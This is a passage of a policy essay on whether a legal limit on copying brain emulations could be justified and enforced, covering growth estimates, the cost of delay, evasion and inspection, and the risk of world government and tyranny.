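Hanson calls his figures conservative because he does not let faster growth speed up invention and he assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together. But he assumes that new capital starts work at once and never wears out, which raises estimated growth. In a variant where technology improves with experience, lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without end. Because the model is so sensitive, it is better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

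### From eighteen months to a few weeks

By the time he wrote *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected an emulation economy to double every few weeks. He thinks the main cause would be factories making labour as fast as they make other capital, though stronger competition and the greater role of computers would also contribute. Running emulations faster than human speed should not add much.

He bases the estimate on two things. One is how growth sped up in past eras. Farming economies grew much faster than foraging ones, and industrial economies much faster than farming ones, so another jump of similar size would bring the doubling time below a month. But two jumps are very little to extrapolate from. An earlier projection by Hanson from the same kind of history gave a median date of about 2025 for a shift to doubling every year or two. He warned that the uncertainties were large, and the shift has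 not happened.

His other reason is the time that today's factories would need to duplicate their own mass. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026), by a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has since provided much better evidence on this. It uses the United States government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder assumes that robots and software replace every worker and that technology otherwise stays as it was in 2017. He then uses a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which the whole set of industries could reproduce itself, and finds that it could double about once a year.

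The series *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates that, with free labour, a machine shop could pay back its own capital in 19 days and a maker of machine tools in 29 days, which fits Hanson's estimate of weeks. But single factories are a misleading guide to the growth of industry as a whole, because a machine shop also needs steel, buildings and electricity, and the industries that supply them copy themselves more slowly. For all industries together, the series gives a doubling time of about ten months if plants run as hard as they would in a national emergency, and six months if no machine ever stops.

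Better use of existing methods could shorten this. The third part reaches four to eight months by removing offices and other things that only human workers need, building cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and reviving older production methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton, which makes it the better choice when labour is nearly free.

Delays in construction make a doubling time of weeks much harder to reach. If new capital takes two months on average to start work, an economy that doubles every month will be four times as large by then. To keep that pace, machinery would have to produce its own value about every 11 days, which only new technology could allow. One reader of the series suggested miniature factories, arguing that most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller, and arrived at a doubling time of five weeks.

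Caplan rejects even the slower figure. On Econlib in 2016 he wrote that the world economy "will never double in size annually, much less monthly", because of political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. In another post there he took "much faster" growth to mean a few extra percentage points a year. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in the comments what piece of infrastructure could not be doubled in a year, however much technology progressed. Binder's tables partly support the answer that none is known, at least among physical goods. They don't cover the political and social bottlenecks Caplan cited, and a copy limit would be one of those.

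### Whether one slow task holds back the rest

The most developed argument against expecting fast growth is that some tasks can't be automated. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call these tasks "weak links". They find that past automation produced gains by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Output still depends on the tasks that haven't been automated. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies the idea to human oversight, and argues that if machines do 99% of the work, the 1% that is oversight will hold back the rest.

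If an economy needs 100 tasks in fixed proportions and machines take over 99 of them, all the workers can move to the last task, so output can rise a hundredfold before it stalls. Binder uses the same reasoning to get a twentyfold rise when one task in 20 is left to people. The last task therefore limits how far output can rise, but at one doubling a year the hundredfold rise would still take nearly seven years, which is long enough to transform an economy and perhaps to automate the last task.

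This objection is weaker for emulations than for other machines, because an emulation can check work as well as the person it came from. Physical work may be harder for emulations. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour can remain a bottleneck if even one essential physical task is beyond machines at any price, and emulations with clumsy bodies might be unable to do such a task. Some customers may also insist on being served by a biological person. If no such task exists, human labour stops being a bottleneck. In the model in Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), machines eventually do all the essential work, output grows in step with computing power, and wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker.

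A legal limit on copying would create a bottleneck in growth. If emulations did all the thinking and their number could not rise, minds would again be the scarce input, and extra hardware would accumulate around them as factories do around people today.

Other recent models add conditions. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), growth speeds up once human thinking is no longer essential, and physical capital, the quantity Binder measures, then becomes the bottleneck. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), collecting data and building capital each give finite growth alone but unbounded growth together. Economists who expect a few extra points of growth and those who expect yearly doubling disagree mostly about whether full automation will happen. Assuming cheap, fully capable emulations mostly settles that question in favor of the second group, so within this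 debate a doubling time of one or two years is a reasonable estimate and a few weeks is speculative.

### Whether rivalry makes producers inventive

Emulations would probably face stronger competition than people do. Hanson expects employers to replace inefficient workers and practices more quickly, and a firm with an excellent team could copy the whole team and take over its market. Caplan, who disputes most of Hanson's book, agrees with this last point. A limit on copying would slow such takeovers, unless firms could buy places under the limit from one another, which would still let good teams displace bad ones.

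It is less clear how much competition encourages invention. The best-known evidence comes from *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005), which studied 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by how small the firms' profit margins were. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

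In their explanation, the effect of competition depends on how close the rivals are. Suppose two equally advanced firms each earn 10, and either could earn 15 by inventing something. Fiercer competition cuts these profits to 2 and 12, so the gain from inventing rises from 5 to 10. A firm that has fallen behind earns nothing now and would earn 10 by catching up. Fiercer competition cuts that profit to 2, so the firm has less reason to try.

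The curve peaks where firms keep about 5% of their sales as profit after paying for capital. Compared with the peak, it implies about 36% fewer weighted patents at a 10% margin and 44% fewer at a zero margin. Hanson expects emulation firms to have lower markups than firms today, which would put them near a zero margin. If the British pattern held for them, free competition would reduce invention.

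That condition is far from certain. Aghion and colleagues tested for cause and effect by using privatisations, European trade reform and rulings against monopolies as outside shocks to competition. But when they measured innovation by research spending, on a much smaller sample, they found a similar curve that was not statistically significant. Data on publicly traded American manufacturers show a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation. According to FORRT's *Competition and Innovation*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Correa (2011) found that the inverted U does not hold.

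The statistician Andrew Gelman objected in *Questions about statistical claims in paper from recent Nobel prize winners* (2025) that the plotted points look more like a curve that rises and flattens than an inverted U. A quadratic curve that flattens must then turn down, so the formula itself may have produced the decline. He later tested this in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025) with a curve that could level off. The result was still an inverted U, with a probability above 99% that the slope was first positive and then negative. However, the model uses the same shape for every industry, and Gelman still doubts that patents and profit margins measure innovation and competition well.

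Even if the finding about rivalry were secure, it would apply only loosely, because it concerns firms competing for customers, not copies competing for jobs. A government could limit copies while keeping markets open, or allow free copying while letting one clan's firm dominate an industry. The claim about rivalry is therefore a weak argument against limiting copies itself. Hanson expects invention to matter less to emulations than to us, since their growth would come mostly from adding inputs. But under a copy limit invention would matter more, because it would be one of the few ways left to raise output.

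### Total output and output per mind

Whether free copying looks beneficial in Hanson's model depends on whether one measures total output or output per mind. Total output grows by 45% a year, but the number of machine minds grows by about 80%, so output per mind halves every two years.

| After ten years | Free copying | Fixed number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 90 times higher | 1.4 times higher |
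| Number of minds | 2,900 times higher | Unchanged |
| Output per mind | 32 times lower | 1.4 times higher |

After ten years of free copying, a biological person who kept a fixed share of the world's capital would be about 90 times richer, but one who lived on wages would be ruined. An emulation's pay would buy 1/32 as many ordinary goods, but her hardware would also cost 1/32 as much, so her loss would depend mainly on how much of her pay she spends on energy and other things whose prices fall more slowly.

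At Hanson's faster estimate of one doubling a month, output would grow about 17 million times in two years, compared with 4 times if it doubled every year. If the number of minds grew by the same factor as output, the average mind would have no more than it had at the start. Whether that counts as an enormous gain depends on whether extra lives add value and on who owns the new output.

Binder measures physical production and doesn't convert it into money, because prices would change drastically. An economy growing at its maximum rate would make machinery, materials and factories, and very little that anyone enjoys. Some output would have to go to consumption for growth to benefit anybody, but Binder finds that an economy reinvesting only half of its output would still double every 20 months.

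One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day. Another replied that automated factories on an alien planet could keep doubling whether or not the native creatures wanted the product. Growth therefore does not need willing consumers, and growth alone is not evidence that anyone benefits, so a defender of free copying cannot justify it by a growth rate alone.

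### What a delay costs in the long run

These differences in output last only while the economy is growing, and physical limits will eventually end that growth. Suppose the ceiling is 10³⁰ times today's output. Reaching it takes about 100 doublings, or about 8 years at one a month, 100 years at one a year, and 2,000 years at one every 20 years. A limit on copying that permanently slowed growth from one doubling a year to one every 20 years would delay reaching the ceiling by about 1,900 years but would not lower it.

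*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) calculates how many potential lives such delays lose. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. If the energy of each star could power 10⁴² computer operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ minds at once. Every century of delay in settling these stars therefore loses about 10³⁸ human lives, or roughly 10²⁹ a second. Even with no digital minds and only 10 billion biological people around each star, the loss is more than 10 trillion lives a second.

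Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants the greatest total of worthwhile lives should put reducing the risk of catastrophe ahead of fast growth, even though the losses from delay seem to be a strong reason to grow as fast as possible and so to reject any copy limit. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades or centuries loses a tiny fraction of the possible lives, whereas a catastrophe that prevents settlement loses all of them. He estimates that lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

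By the same argument, a limit on copying that delayed the ceiling by 100 years, out of a billion years spent there, would lose one ten-millionth of the total. The 1,900-year delay would lose about two millionths. Both losses would amount to huge numbers of lives. But anyone who holds the total view and cites these losses in favor of free copying must also accept that a limit causing the 100-year delay would be worth having if it raised the chance of a good long-run future by more than one in 10 million.

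People who care mainly about those alive now would weigh a delay differently, because nearly all of those people would die before a 100-year delay ended. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If output doubled every 20 months, it would reach that level in about five and a half years, not counting the time needed to build the first robots. At 3.5% growth a year it would take about 65 years, and many of today's poor would die before then.

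Bostrom accepts that speed matters much more on a person-affecting view, because people must survive to benefit, and that holders of this view have to weigh deaths from old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Jones (2024) gives a reason for caution that does not depend on future generations. Each increase in wealth is worth less to a person than the last, so under standard assumptions even explosive growth cannot make up for a small probability of extinction. For people now alive, the growth argument is therefore strong against a limit that delays gains to the poor, but weaker if free copying is itself dangerous.

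Sceptics of restriction who appeal to the very long run have to argue that a limit might stop the economy from ever reaching the ceiling, or might give control of the future to someone who would use it worse, rather than that it would slow growth. If a limit made permanent stagnation even one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would be 100,000 times the loss from the 100-year delay. This could happen, for example, if the authority enforcing the limit never gave up its power.

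If one country limited copying and another doubled its output every year, a two-year lead would give the second country four times the output of an otherwise equal rival, and Binder expects military power to follow industrial output. He doubts that any national ban would last, because breaking it would be so profitable. From an impartial point of view, however, losing to a faster rival is a disaster only if the rival's values are worse, since a rival that treated its copies just as well would fill the same stars with equally good lives.

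Supporters of restriction can use the same arithmetic. If unlimited competition has even a small chance of replacing worthwhile minds with drudges or unconscious modules, it puts the whole long-run future at risk to gain a century. Neither side has measured these probabilities. The case against restriction depends on showing that a limit is more likely to become permanent, or to fail against rivals, than free copying is to destroy what makes the future worth having.

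## What it would take to enforce a limit on copying

A copy limit holds wages above running costs, which makes each forbidden copy more profitable, so some people will try to evade the limit. Evasion undermines a copy limit more than it does most laws, because those who break the limit can multiply while those who obey it cannot. By contrast, a country where 1% of people cheat on their taxes still collects most of the revenue.

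### How a small leak grows

Suppose a hidden group starts as one millionth of the population and doubles every month while everyone else keeps to a fixed number. Twenty doublings multiply the group about a millionfold, so in about 20 months it is as large as the rest of the population. If it doubled once a year, which is closer to what present technology would allow, it would need 20 years. Starting with a group a thousand times smaller adds only about ten doublings.

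Inspectors can slow the growth by shutting down hidden copies. If they shut down 10% during each doubling period, the group needs about 24 periods to catch up instead of 20. If they shut down 40%, it needs about 76. The group shrinks only if they shut down more than half in each period, which is a month at the faster growth rate and a year at the slower one.

Twenty months is close to a worst case. A group making copies in secret also needs secret hardware, and it cannot build computers without a long chain of suppliers. If it buys them instead, it can grow only as fast as it can divert machines from legal factories, and its purchases leave records. But a country that openly refuses the limit has its own suppliers and does not need to hide. If it had 1% of the world's emulations and doubled them every year, it would match everyone else in under seven years.

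### What enforcers would have to watch

In 1994 Hanson wrote that willing uploads would keep copying themselves "if not forcibly prevented". Preventing this would require monitoring much more than the number of registered people.

| Way round the limit | What enforcers would have to watch |
|---|---|
| Running extra copies on unregistered machines | Computer factories, hardware sales, power use and waste heat |
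| Running the permitted copies faster | The speed of every mind |
| Disguising a mind as an ordinary program | What every large computer is running |
| Saving a copy to restart later | Storage devices |
| Replacing whole minds with modules | Which programs count as minds |
| Moving to a place without the limit | Every country, and eventually every space colony |

A limit on the number of copies alone would fail, because a clan with ten permitted copies could run them a thousand times faster and do the work of 10,000. The limit would have to apply to the number of copies multiplied by their speed, which makes it in effect a limit on computing power. Hanson thinks emulations could weight votes by speed in the same way, but notes that this would require intrusive monitoring.

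Saved copies are easier to hide than running ones. In a 1994 article, Hanson assumes that a mind needs about 10¹⁵ bits of memory, or 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of today's largest hard drives. Drives in a cupboard use no power. If a raid destroys every running copy but misses one saved copy, the group running them can start again. The copies may not have agreed to any of this. Hanson warns that an upload who loses a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies working as slaves "in various hidden corners".

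Running copies give off heat, which is harder to hide. Hanson imagined emulations with bodies 7 millimetres tall, thinking about 260 times faster than people and using about 16 watts each. A trillion of them would use 16 terawatts, a little less than humanity uses now. A hidden group of a million would need 16 megawatts, about as much electricity as 13,000 American homes, and could pass for an ordinary data centre. After ten doublings the group would need 16 gigawatts, the output of about 16 large nuclear reactors. Someone would probably notice, and the group would still be only a thousandth of the population. Enforcers would then have ten more doublings to act, which would take ten years at the slower rate but only ten months at the faster one.

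Inspectors could locate a computer by its heat, but they would have to look inside to learn what it was running. They would need a definition of a mind, and any definition creates an incentive to build something that falls just outside it. If the limit counted whole emulations, employers would have a new reason to split workers into the unconscious modules that Bostrom fears.

### What would make the job easier

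Hanson thinks the surveillance needed to regulate copying would be hard to manage, but several features of the world he describes in *The Age of Em* would help enforcers. He expects most emulations to live in a few dense city-states, because those running at a thousand times human speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of one another. To them, a worker at a hidden site 1,000 kilometres away would seem to answer every question about seven seconds late, which would matter little for drafting contracts but would make it hard to work closely with others.

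Hanson also expects emulations to want reliable records of who was copied from whom, and usually to be able to verify each other's identities. An employer could then check whether a worker had a permit. Mind theft would cause great moral outrage, so clans would have a reason to help the police find stolen copies of their members. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand clans that share legal liability, so a court could fine a whole clan for one illegal copy.

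The police could use copies too. A short-lived copy of an officer could read a clan's private records, report only whether the clan had broken the law, and then end without passing on anything else it had learned. Hanson describes a related device, a "safe", in which two emulations each put a copy of themselves. The copies discuss whatever they like, and only a single yes or no comes out. An inspector could use one to check a data centre without learning the owner's trade secrets.

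Both sides would have to trust the inspection equipment. Assadi's paper for the Center for the Governance of AI, *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, describes a 2015 contest about nuclear inspections. Contestants wrote software that compared a measured object with a real warhead and answered only yes or no. The software had to look honest to expert readers and pass its tests, but also approve objects that were not warheads. The winning program did this by changing the number of bytes it analysed. A clan that supplied the software for its own inspection could try the same trick, and an inspector who supplied it could use it to steal secrets.

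Enforcement would also need a very large staff. If inspectors spent an hour a month on each of a trillion emulations, about 1.4 billion of them would have to work without a break. Copying a few trusted officers would provide enough inspectors, but the enforcers would then be the only people free to copy themselves at will. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among emulations than among humans, because a ruler can run faster than everyone else, put short-lived copies of himself in posts that require trust, and use safes to reassure wary citizens. Past rulers had to persuade or frighten many other people into doing the government's work, and any of those people could refuse. A ruler who staffs the police with his own copies doesn't depend on other people in this way, whether his aims are good or bad.

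Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. In Shulman's view, such groups could make global coordination problems easier to solve, but their strength and unity could also increase the risk that they override human values.

### Three ways to escape an unchosen future

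Assadi asks more generally how anyone could stop competition from deciding what happens. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, and his main historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from each piece of land, so they were more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had chosen this for humanity. Free copying could work the same way if the clans that accept the hardest lives displace the rest.

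Assadi sees three possible escapes: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence over attack.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority, and notes that it has arguably never existed. Such an authority could ban a profitable practice everywhere at once, so nobody would fall behind competitors by obeying. Any other single top decision-maker, which Bostrom calls a singleton, could do the same.

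States might build a world government by gradually giving up powers to international bodies, or one state might conquer the others. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration might take a nation from 15% to, say, 95%. The 95% figure is too high, because the same growth relative to everyone else would take the nation to about 75%. Copying could still provide the acceleration needed to reach 95%, which would take just under seven doublings of the nation's output if everyone else's stayed constant. A limit that all countries but one obeyed could therefore lead to world conquest by the country that ignored it.

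*The Time of Perils* (2025) is more optimistic about unification. It argues that several prominent theories of international relations predict that humanity, if it avoids extinction, will come under a "world system of governance", meaning institutions and norms that can settle disputes, build trust and reduce competition between great powers. Such a system might be much weaker than a copy limit requires, since states can settle disputes peacefully without letting foreign inspectors into every data centre.

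People sometimes coordinate strongly enough to solve shared problems without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing area into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot every day so that everyone had a turn at the best places, and the fishers monitored this themselves. On a larger scale, sovereign states agreed to restrict the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

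A limit on copying would be harder to enforce than either. A fisher can see a rival's boat in the wrong place, but nobody can see an extra copy from outside the building. The gain from cheating is also much larger. Assadi discusses a proposal, designed for climate treaties, in which each country deposits money that it loses if it breaks the agreement. A country that secretly let its output double every year for two years would gain about 2.3 years' worth of its present output and end with an economy four times as large. Few governments could deposit enough to outweigh that.

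Better technology might help enforce a limit. Assadi mentions reliable lie detection, cryptographic proofs that reveal only one fact, and robots that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. He thinks it is too early to be confident in any of them, because the same progress could make deception easier. Emulations might also agree more readily than people do if a thousand clans came to matter more than two hundred states, though any clan could still defect.

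If defending territory takes far fewer resources than attacking it, a community can ignore its competitors. It could then keep its own limit on copying, but it could not impose one on anyone else. Before ships could reach them, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents. The expansion of the universe will eventually isolate groups of galaxies in much the same way.

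Assadi then turns the three escapes into a lower bound. If an evolutionary future is certain when all three fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

If each of the three steps has a 60% chance of failure, the chance that all three fail is about 22%. The chance of failure should probably rise after the first step, since a world that could not unite is also less likely to agree. Failure chances of 70%, 85% and 70% give 42%. To get below 5% with equal chances at every step, a person would have to be at least 63% confident in each escape. Assadi does not recommend any figures, but he argues that dismissing an evolutionary future requires a specific set of confident beliefs.

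This is a bound on the chance that the future goes unchosen, whether or not such a future would be bad. If the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 42%, the chance of restricting copying everywhere is at most 58%. The real chance is lower, because a world government might not want a limit or might not last. Assadi notes that a world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life. He adds that people who think competition usually overrides choice should doubt their own ability to stop it by making good choices.

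### Limits that do not need a world state

A single country could set a minimum wage for emulations. In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson agreed that this could force wages up, but said it would put the country at a disadvantage against competitors. The further the minimum rose above the market wage, the harder businesses would try to evade it with hidden copies, and he thought draconian enforcement might be necessary.

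Suppose running an emulation costs 1 unit an hour, the minimum wage is 2, and a hidden copy will work for 1. An employer then saves 8,760 units a year by hiding a copy that works around the clock. If inspectors catch 1% of hidden copies each year, the fine must exceed 876,000 units to deter the employer, which is a century of running costs. If they catch half, it only has to exceed 17,520. An illegal copy owns nothing that a court could take, so the fine would have to fall on the employer or the clan.

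A hidden group catches up with the legal population at the difference between their growth rates, so it catches up more slowly under a milder limit. In the table, a hidden group starts at one millionth of the population and doubles every year.

| What the rule allows the legal population to do | Years until the hidden group catches up |
|---|---|
| Stay at a fixed number | 20 |
| Double every 5 years | 25 |
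| Double every 2 years | 40 |
| Double every 14 months | 140 |

The last rule slows legal growth by only a seventh but gives enforcers seven times as long as a fixed cap does. It also leaves less profit in evasion. However, it protects wages much less than a fixed cap does, because the legal population still grows about 380-fold in ten years, compared with about 1,000-fold under free copying. A slow-growth rule or a modest tax can therefore give people time to acquire shares or insurance, but it can't keep most copies comfortable indefinitely.

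Rules about how copies live may be easier to enforce than rules about how many there are. Under a cap, an illegal copy who reports her employer may be deleted as a result, so everyone involved has a reason to keep quiet. If the law instead requires that every copy own herself and start with enough savings, a copy who gets neither can expect to benefit from going to the police. Employers might respond by copying only people who would never complain, and a copy can't report anything if her employer controls all her messages. Still, such a rule gives enforcers millions of potential witnesses, and one country can adopt it without waiting for others.

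Work can move abroad to avoid any national rule. A country that wants to keep its standards could tax or refuse services from countries without them, but it would then grow more slowly than those countries. It can tolerate slower growth if its neighbours are peaceful or its defences are strong, so even partial limits depend to some degree on the third of Assadi's escapes.

### A state with no rivals

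The best-known argument against a world authority is Caplan's chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), in a book on global catastrophic risks. Caplan begins by noting that the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last long. In draft extracts he posted on Econlib in 2005, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao, and that Hitler's regime ended in military defeat within thirteen years. He then asks whether these regimes were bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

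Caplan thinks that how long a regime lasts depends mainly on whether its new leaders are as committed as the old ones. While free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn tends to weaken their commitment. A world state would not face this choice. According to the passage Assadi quotes, its leaders would have no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and the state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even help it survive, since "Avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than avoiding only the changes that threaten the regime.

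Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. He wrote on Econlib in 2008 that this was a guess and that he had never lost sleep over it. The figure covers every route to such a state, so it is not an estimate of the risk from a copy limit. But he warned that exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify a world government, and said that people who want countries to unite against a threat should consider whether "unification itself is the greater threat".

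Copyable minds make his argument stronger. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that totalitarian states have typically fallen through war, resistance or failed succession. A world state has no foreign enemies to defeat it. Surveillance that can find a hidden copy can also find a conspiracy. A ruler who can save a copy of himself needs no successor, because whenever he dies, grows inflexible or has doubts, his officials can restore the version that first took power.

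An emulated ruler's ability to copy himself removes one of the main reasons for thinking that tyranny must end. In the forum discussion *Could a ‘permanent global totalitarian state’ ever be permanent?*, the original poster argued that dynasties decay because a ruler's children inherit a random mixture of genes and drift back towards the average. One reply was that a world government might use genetic engineering to make people more docile. An emulated ruler would not need to do that, since his copy would inherit all his traits.

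Supporters of world government can answer that its design matters. One of Caplan's readers, Herb Kahler, argued in 2005 that a single authority is coming anyway, and that one people had planned and voted for, with a constitution and divided powers, would be safer than an empire that grew up by accident. He added that without a foreign enemy, a would-be dictator would lack the usual excuse for emergency powers. Another reader replied that governments already ignore their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects had nowhere else to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also argues that people can't "vote with their feet" against a government that rules everywhere.

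Kahler's reply also applies poorly to a copy limit. Hidden copies could be anywhere and would be multiplying, so a government enforcing the limit would always have an enemy to point to and could justify nearly any search as a hunt for copies.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the long-run future is likely to be, rejects the view that even a global dictatorship would have a good chance of bringing about a mostly great future. It reports that a surprising number of people who read its drafts held this view, because they thought a dictator with superintelligent advisers and ample time would work out what is truly valuable and come to want it. In the essay's view, better advice corrects errors of fact and logic, but people who start from different values and reflect in different ways may still end up far apart, and some may not care what their reflection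 shows.

Forethought argues that much past moral progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up through protests, strikes and argument, but that people could design digital minds that never complain, even about servitude that is bad for them. A regime that controlled all copying would decide which minds existed, and so whether anyone was left who would object.

### Decay without competition

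Even a world government that nobody abused might work badly. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), Hanson notes that some systems improve with time while others decay. Open industries and ecosystems keep finding new solutions. Large software systems become so tangled that programmers eventually throw them away, and legal codes grow complicated and hard to change. Older firms grow more slowly than young ones, industries with very few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Hanson asks whether global governance is more like an open industry or an ageing firm. He adds that a mistake by a single world government would affect everybody.

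Hanson asks whether a world government that enforced the limit would decay, and the evidence is indirect. Ageing firms and empires mostly failed while newer rivals grew up around them, so their history doesn't show how long an institution would last without rivals. But it does suggest that nothing would replace a world government that decayed, because it would have no rivals to take over its work. The limit on copying would then fail too, perhaps after it had already damaged growth.

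Opponents of restriction sometimes fear both that a world authority would last forever and that it would decay. These fears partly conflict, because an authority that decays for lack of rivals is less likely to become a permanent tyranny. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that present forms of government don't seem able to manage a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. But he suggests that one might be competent enough to survive if it used "futarchy", a system he has long promoted in which voters choose goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. If its goal was to preserve itself while keeping residents content, it could stop rivals from appearing while humanity slowly shrank towards extinction.

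Carlsmith, who favours some restraint on rivals who value growth itself, also warns that people who call for more central control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a different one. The result could be tyranny, incompetence, a uniform world culture, or authorities that behave like a guild and keep newcomers out. He doubts whether such control is possible at all, because the rulers would have to anticipate conflicts among themselves and gradual changes in their own values, without freezing the world so completely that nobody can learn anything new.

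### Whether other dangers require the same powers

Supporters of restriction can reply that the world may need a strong global authority anyway, in which case a copy limit adds little extra risk. The main source for this argument is Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which hypothesises that at some level of technology, civilisation almost certainly suffers devastation by default. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb could be made from just a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Banning all three would be nearly impossible, and a single angry person could destroy a city.

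Bostrom thinks the danger arises because governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing highly illegal things, and countries can't reliably solve the gravest global coordination problems when vital national interests stand in the way. Making a vulnerable world safe would take far more preventive policing and global governance than exist now.

A regime that could prevent homemade bombs could almost certainly enforce a copy limit as well. Preventive policing has to stop nearly every bomb because a single one is a catastrophe, but a single illegal copy does hardly any harm, so enforcers can miss many copies as long as they find more than half in each doubling period. If the hypothesis is true and governments respond to it, they will already have the means to limit copying.

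How far this supports restriction depends on how likely the hypothesis is. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, a commenter pointed out that Bostrom says the reason for building such capacities is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, and that he also discusses the dangers of surveillance and global governance. The critic accepted this and agreed that Bostrom offers one consideration in favour of such powers, not a final verdict.

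Almost everyone would want the police to stop a homemade nuclear bomb, so a regime that did only that might keep public support with narrow powers. A copy limit, by contrast, would forbid a transaction that the original, the copy, the lender and the client all want. Police would have to search ordinary businesses every day, and the gains from corrupting them would be very large. People who accept surveillance to prevent mass murder could reasonably refuse to let the same officials decide how many people may exist.

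### How likely success would have to be

A simple formula shows how these risks trade off. Let a successful limit on copying have a value of 1, free competition a value of u, and a failed attempt at restriction a value of t. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, its expected value is s + (1 − s)t. This is more than u only if

s > (u − t) / (1 − t)

One estimate of u is 0.24, the share of the best possible total welfare that a market reaches if copying stops when lives are just above neutral. If failure is worth nothing, as extinction would be, restriction is worth trying if it has more than a 24% chance of success. If failure means a lasting tyranny full of bad lives, with t = −0.5, the threshold rises to about 49%. The next table also includes values of u for markets where copying stops when lives are well above neutral or just below it.

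| Where free competition ends | u | Threshold if t = 0 | If t = −0.5 | If t = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well above neutral | 0.94 | 94% | 96% | 98% |
| Just above neutral | 0.24 | 24% | 49% | 75% |
| Just below neutral | −0.32 | Any chance | 12% | 56% |

If ordinary emulations would live fairly well under free competition, and failure would be at least as bad as extinction, restriction would be worth trying only if it were almost certain to succeed. If their lives would be just below neutral, restriction can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed, unless failure would be terrible. The estimate of u, the value of free competition, also has to include the far future. If competition eventually leaves the world to rivals who value only growth, u could fall to zero even though the first emulations lived well. If the value of failure is t = −0.5, restriction would then need more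 than a 33% chance of success.

The formula treats every failure as a disaster, and many would not be. A treaty might collapse after five years, or hidden copies might overrun a limit, and the world would return to free competition having lost little but time. If r is the chance of a tyranny, and every other failure leads back to u, an attempt is worth making when

s(1 − u) > r(u − t)

With u = 0.24 and t = −0.5, this requires success to be about as likely as tyranny. An attempt with a 10% chance of success, a 10% chance of tyranny and an 80% chance of harmless failure almost exactly breaks even. With t = −2, success must be about three times as likely as tyranny.

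Measures that concentrate little power do better under this version of the formula. Suppose a group of countries agrees on a tax and a minimum standard for copies, with a 20% chance of raising the value of the future from 0.24 to 0.4 and a 0.1% chance of opening the way to tyranny. The expected gain is 0.032 and the expected loss is 0.0007. The even gamble on a world state would gain much more if it succeeded, but its expected gain is only 0.002. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But the modest agreement would still have the higher expected value if its chance of working were only 2%.
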